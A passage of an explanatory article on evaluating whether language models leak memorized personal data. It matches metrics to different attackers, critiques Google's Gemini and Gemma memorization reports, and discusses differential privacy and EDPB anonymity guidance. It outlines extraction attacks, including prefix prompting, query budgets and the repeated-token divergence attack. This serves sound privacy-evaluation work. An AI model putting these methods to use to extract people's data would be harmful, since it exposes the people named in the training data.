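
| How the model gets the address | Chance with the model | Chance with a model that never saw her data | Chance without any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses among four flats | 25% | 25% | 25% |
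| Memorized it | 25% | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Works it out from clues | 25% | 25% | 1 in 1,000 |

In the last row, a model that never saw Ellison's data does equally well, so the corrected rate is zero, which is correct as a measure of whether the model memorized her address. But an attacker who couldn't have interpreted the clues without help is now 250 times as likely to find her. Detecting that increase requires a comparison with what the attacker could do without any model.

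## Which measure fits which attacker, and what do published evaluations report?

The right test depends on what the attacker wants. Someone looking for Marta Ellison's address doesn't need the model to repeat the email it came from, but her address is no use to a competitor who wants a company's training data. The table suggests a test for each of five attackers. Its query budgets are rough guesses, so a tester who knows the limits of a particular service should use those instead.

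| The attacker wants | Unit to score | Tolerance | Query budget | Average or worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's card number | Field: the number | Up to about 1,000 remaining candidates | Thousands | Worst case |
| Any working credentials | Field: the whole login or key | None | Millions, over many prompts | Average |
| One person's address | Field: the address | Any format, if it leads to the right home | Hundreds | Worst case |
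| A diagnosis | Fact | Any wording with the same meaning | A few per person | Worst case, plus the share of false diagnoses |
| Proprietary text | Passage | A few edits, or the same content reworded | Millions | Average |

The card thief can correct a number that is slightly wrong, so the tester should count how many candidate numbers the thief would have to try. A limit of 1,000 matches the number of candidates left by the card industry's looser truncation rule. The thief is after one particular person, who gains nothing if the model protects most other customers.

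An attacker harvesting logins or access keys can discard a faulty one and try the next, so only complete, working credentials count. The attacker doesn't care whose they are and can judge whether the attack is worth running by the average number obtained per thousand queries.

For the stalker, "Flat 3, 12 Mill Lane" and "12 Mill Ln, no. 3" are the same address, while "Flat 3, 21 Mill Lane" is a different one, even though it has nearly the same tokens as the first. The prompts should contain what a stalker would know, such as Ellison's name and employer, instead of the text that came before the address in the email.

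An insurer or employer can act on a diagnosis in any wording, so the tester has to score whether the model reveals the diagnosis, rather than whether it repeats the exact wording. A false diagnosis reveals nothing true about the person but can still lead to someone losing a job, so the table also lists false diagnoses as something to report.

A competitor wants as much text as possible, and no single passage matters much, so the right measure is the average share of text recovered. Republishing a manual requires a near-verbatim copy, but a reworded copy is good enough for training a rival model. Barbero and colleagues generated a million outputs to search for such copies.

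The usual test, an exact match on 50 tokens after a single greedy query, fits none of the five rows because none of these attackers would be limited to those conditions. It takes little compute and is useful for comparing models.

### A ten-digit number in a 50-token suffix

Google's Gemini and Gemma models cut numbers into single digits, each of which is a token, according to the Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). A ten-digit phone number written without spaces is then ten tokens long. Suppose that such a number opens a 50-token suffix and that 40 tokens of ordinary text follow it. Here are three possible outputs:

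| Output | Exact match | Within five edits | Tokens correct | Reveals the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number right, all later tokens wrong | No | No | 20% | Yes |
| Five digits wrong, the rest right | No | Yes | 90% | No |
| All ten digits wrong, the rest right | No | No | 80% | No |

The only output that reveals the number fails both pass-or-fail tests and gets the lowest fractional score. An output with half the digits wrong passes the test that allows five edits, yet it leaves nearly 15 million candidates for the number.

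Extraction probabilities for the whole suffix have the same problem. Suppose a 50-token suffix starts with a ten-digit number, and the model gives each digit a probability of 0.99 and each of the 40 later tokens 0.95. A sample then has a 90% chance of containing the right number but only a 12% chance of matching all 50 tokens. If the number comes at the end of the suffix instead, the model has to generate the 40 other tokens before reaching it, whereas an attacker who had those tokens would put them in the prompt.

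An exact match on the whole suffix guarantees that the number is right. But a high exact-match rate can overstate the privacy risk, because many of the matching passages may be licences or log files with no personal data, and because the number may also appear in the prefix, where the model can copy it.

Scoring the number alone avoids most of these errors, but short strings are easier to guess. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B with every suffix length from 1 to 50 tokens. With one token, greedy decoding matched 65% of the training passages and 58% of the unseen passages, so about nine in ten of the training matches would be expected without memorization. With 50 tokens, hardly any of the training matches would be expected without memorization.

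*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) adjusts for easily guessed suffixes by dividing the suffix's probability after the prompt by its probability without the prompt. If the prompt raises the probability of a country's name from 20% to 40%, the name scores 2. A phone number whose probability rises from 1 in 10 million to 1% scores 100,000. In the paper's examples, the low scorers were items such as places and political figures, while a web search found very few results for the high scorers.

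### Scoring personal data by field

An early example of scoring fields instead of passages is *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, by Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023). They distinguished three attacks:

- In extraction, the attacker generates text and collects whatever personal details turn up. Precision is the share of collected details that really are in the training data, and recall is the share of the training data's details that the attacker collects.
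- In reconstruction, the attacker has a sentence with one detail blanked out and has to fill the gap.
- In inference, the attacker also has a list of candidates that includes the right one.

Precision and recall suit the harvester. If a model prints 200 different phone numbers, and 150 of them are among the 10,000 in its training data, precision is 75% and recall is 1.5%. The attack recovers a small part of the data, but the harvester wastes little time on false numbers. Inference better fits an employer who wonders which of a few illnesses an applicant has.

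Recent studies differ in what they count as a hit and what information they assume the attacker has. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) separates verbatim memorization, where the prompt is the text immediately before the personal detail, from associative memorization, where the prompt contains related information such as the owner's name. Testing for verbatim memorization fits an attacker who has a redacted document, while testing for associative memorization is closer to the stalker's case.

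The study counts a hit if the detail appears unbroken anywhere in the output, so "still 555-0142" counts even though the extra word shifts the number's position. The rule could also count an output that lists ten colleagues' numbers and attributes Ellison's to someone else, and longer outputs have more chances to score a hit.

*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) tested models after extra training on smaller datasets. For each 50-token prefix, it drew 32 samples of up to 25 tokens at a temperature of 1. Success rose sharply as the prefix grew from 25 to 50 tokens and only slightly beyond that. On one dataset, a model without the extra training sometimes did worse with longer prefixes. Carlini and colleagues, by contrast, nearly doubled GPT-J's exact rate by lengthening the prefix from 50 to 450 tokens. The two tests differ too much for either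 result to settle how long a prefix should be.

#### Parts of a field

A tester can also score parts of a field separately. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) gave Pythia-6.9B the 80 tokens before each phone number. The model reproduced 3.28% of the numbers in full but 19.67% of the area codes. An attacker gains very little from the area code, because it can often be guessed from where the person lives and the other seven digits still leave 10 million candidates. Larger models generally got more area codes right, but not more of the remaining digits.

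These percentages match 2 and 12 numbers out of 61, so the test set may have been small. If those counts are right, a third complete number would have raised the rate to 4.9%.

The paper also scores email addresses and IP addresses part by part. Pythia-1.4B reproduced 20.56% of the usernames in email addresses and 28.50% of the domains, the part after the @ sign. A domain can be easy to guess for anyone who knows the person's employer. An IP address consists of four numbers, such as 8.8.8.8. Pythia-6.9B got the first number right 32.28% of the time and the last 19.69%. The first number is often conventional (many home networks use addresses that begin with 192.168), so guessing may explain some of the difference.

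Part-by-part scores are useful if the tester also works out what each part is worth to an attacker. Averaging the parts of a phone number into one score would repeat the main fault of the fractional rate.

### Google's figures for Gemini and Gemma

Google has published results for several generations of models from the usual prefix test, which prompts a model with 50 tokens from a passage and compares its output with the next 50. For *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google sampled more than 700,000 training documents. It called a passage "exactly memorized" if every token matched and "approximately memorized" if the output was within an edit distance of 10%, so the approximate rate is a near-verbatim rate, not a fractional one.

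*Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) uses the same definitions. The openly downloadable Gemma models have older results too, in *Gemma* (2024), and *Gemma 2* (2024):

| Report | Approximate compared with exact | Personal data in memorized outputs |
|---|---|---|
| *Gemma* | About 1.5 times as much | Some, of lower severity |
| *Gemma 2* | Higher | Lower-severity data in 0.00026%, no high-severity data |
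| *Gemma 3 Technical Report* | About 24 times as much | None found |
| *Gemini 2.5* | A larger share than before for some models | None found |

The two 2025 reports also found that their models memorize long passages at a much lower rate than Google's earlier models. As the total fell, near copies came to account for most of it. For every passage that Gemma 3 reproduced exactly, it reproduced more than 20 others within the tolerance, so the exact rate alone would have missed nearly all the memorized passages.

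*Gemini 2.5* describes approximate memorization as "a less severe form of memorization". That description is reasonable for a news article with a few words changed, but for personal data the severity depends on which parts of the text changed.

#### Finding no personal data

The testers used Google's Sensitive Data Protection service to search for personal data in the outputs classified as memorized. The service detects patterns such as phone numbers and account numbers, and rates each find as low, medium or high severity. According to both 2025 reports, it ignores context and raises many false alarms, so it probably overestimates the amount of personal data.

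The order of the two steps creates an error in the opposite direction. The tool searches for personal data only in outputs that match, or nearly match, the training text for 50 tokens. If a model gives Ellison's correct phone number and then continues with a different sentence, the output fails the first step and is never searched. The result therefore shows only that the tool detected no personal data in the sample's long copied passages, and doesn't measure how often the models reveal a phone number.

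Sample size also limits what an evaluation can rule out. If a random sample of 700,000 documents contains no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 4 in a million, at 95% confidence. In a collection of a billion documents, that rate would mean more than 4,000 cases. A user of the model would hardly notice a rate that low, but it could be serious for the people described in those documents.

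Google's testers also tried an attack devised by Nasr and colleagues, in which a prompt full of repeated tokens makes a chat model stop following instructions and produce unrelated text. They used 3,750 prompts built from 125 different characters. The Gemini 2.5 models diverged about 59% of the time, and roughly 0.2% of the resulting text matched training data. If the 0.2% is a share of outputs, it represents four or five outputs. The matching text was often standard code or web content. This attack requires no prefix, so it is closer than the main test to what a harvester would do.

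#### A model trained with differential privacy

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues repeated the main test on about a million samples for *VaultGemma* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter model that Google trained from the start with differential privacy. They detected no exact or approximate memorization, whereas every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison had a detectable amount.

Here a mathematical guarantee supports the measurement. The strength of the protection, ε, is at most 2 for each training sequence of 1,024 tokens. By the simplest version of the formula for reconstruction, training could raise the chance of guessing a card number from 1 in 10 million to at most about 1 in 1.4 million. However, the guarantee covers each repeated sequence separately, and some documents could enter the training data up to seven times, so it is weaker for a secret that appears in several places. The protection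 also makes the model less capable, roughly comparable to ordinary models from five years earlier.

*Gemma 4 Technical Report* states that Google filtered "certain personal information" out of the training data for the newer Gemma 4 and tried to reduce the risk that the model would recite passages. Filtering should reduce leaks, but a reader can't calculate an extraction rate from a description of the filter.

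#### The 0.9 threshold

Barbero and colleagues attribute a similarity threshold of 0.9 to the Gemini 2.5 report and call it standard. The report's section on memorization sets a maximum edit distance of 10% rather than a similarity threshold. Similarity is 1 minus the relative edit distance, so the conversion to 0.9 is fair.

The two studies apply the threshold to different texts, though. Google's testers compare 50 tokens with the one suffix that followed the prefix in the training data, while Barbero and colleagues compare a whole generated question and answer with whichever training example is closest. Two 400-token texts could differ by 40 tokens, enough to change every number in a maths problem, and still reach 0.9.

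Google's definition also doesn't specify whether edits are counted in tokens or characters. Fifty tokens are roughly 200 characters of English, so 10% would be either 5 tokens or 20 characters. With 20 characters of edits allowed, an output could get every digit of a phone number wrong and still count as approximately memorized.

### What European guidance asks for

In the EU, anonymous data falls outside the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so a developer has a strong reason to argue that a model trained on personal data is itself anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the national data protection authorities, explained in Opinion 28/2024 how to judge such a claim. It has to be decided case by case. Two likelihoods must both be "insignificant" for any person whose data went into the training, taking into account the means that someone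 is reasonably likely to use:

1. the likelihood of extracting that person's data directly from the model; and
2. the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not.

The words "for any data subject" make this a worst-case standard. An extraction rate of 0.01% wouldn't satisfy it if the model readily output one person's address. The phrase "intentionally or not" extends the standard to ordinary users who receive private data without trying to extract it.

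Under the opinion, regulators should look at how much testing the developer did and which attacks it covered, including attempts to make the model repeat training data. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the kind of attack tested. A model that anyone can download may need more testing than one that only employees can use. The documentation should ideally include measures of how likely re-identification is and reports of the test results, including who tested the model, when and how.

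The opinion's guidance on anonymity doesn't set a matching rule, such as a length of 50 tokens, an exact match or a particular similarity score. But it mentions that people may be able to extract "accurate or inaccurate" personal data from a model, which is hard to reconcile with a test that counts only exact copies.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted in July, come closer to addressing partial matches. An attack's result need only be "sufficiently close" and reliable enough for someone to tell a person apart from others and treat them differently. Success against a single person is enough. The passage gives no number for "sufficiently close", but a card number with one wrong digit might well qualify.

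In one of the draft's examples, an attacker estimates the salaries of everyone in a large organization, and the method succeeds for one employee. The attacker knows that the method has worked but not for whom, so the EDPB doesn't treat the attack as effective. An evaluation that counts every correct output as a leak, whether or not the attacker could recognize it as correct, would therefore be stricter than the draft on this point.

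The draft also describes how to tell whether a disclosure depends on someone's own data, for example by removing that person's records and checking whether the same conclusion follows. For a language model, this would mean retraining without Ellison's emails, which is usually too expensive. Matched controls are a cheaper approximation. Under the draft, inferring something about her from facts about the general population doesn't count against the claim of anonymity.

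The consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), so the wording may change.

### What an evaluation has to state

An extraction rate means little without the details of the test behind it. At a minimum, a reader needs to know:

- **The passages.** The 45.0% exact rate for GPT-Neo came from passages that organisers had chosen because the model could complete them. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* drew 50,000 web passages at random with no such selection. Rates from the two kinds of sample aren't comparable. For privacy, the evaluation should also state how many of the passages contain personal data.
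- **The whole prompt.** This includes the length of the prefix and anything that comes before it. The same study scores each passage both alone and after an added document. Many chat products insert search results or files into the prompt, so a test with a bare prefix may not describe them.
- **The number of attempts.** A rate needs the decoding method, its settings and the number of samples per prompt.
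- **The rule for a match.** The evaluation should give the unit, the tolerance and the formula. Al Sahili and colleagues define Hamming distance as the share of wrong tokens, which can't exceed 1, but their best generation method has a printed value of 15.858. Read as tokens out of 50, this means that 68% of the tokens were right. Read as a percentage, it means 84%. The first reading is probably correct, because Yu and colleagues reported similar values as numbers of tokens.
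- **The false-positive rate.** The corrected rate of 2.64% that Cooper and colleagues found for OLMo 2 32B depends on a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On the same passages, it was about 9% when they allowed 1% and about 18% when they allowed 10%.
- **The counts and the worst case.** Two hits out of 61 are much weaker evidence than 2,000 out of 61,000. An average should come with the extraction probability of the most exposed record.
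- **The system tested.** A downloaded model and a hosted service with output filters can give different results even if the weights are identical.

An evaluation can report all of this in a few sentences, as in this invented example: "We drew 2,000 customers' phone numbers at random from the training data and gave the model, without output filters, only the 50 tokens before each one. We took 32 samples per prompt at temperature 1, from the full vocabulary. The complete number appeared for 31 customers. In the same test with 2,000 numbers that weren't in the training data, none appeared. The most exposed number had an extraction probability of 40%." A reader can work out that an attacker with 32 tries per customer would get about 1.6% of the numbers, and that two tries would probably be enough for the most exposed one.
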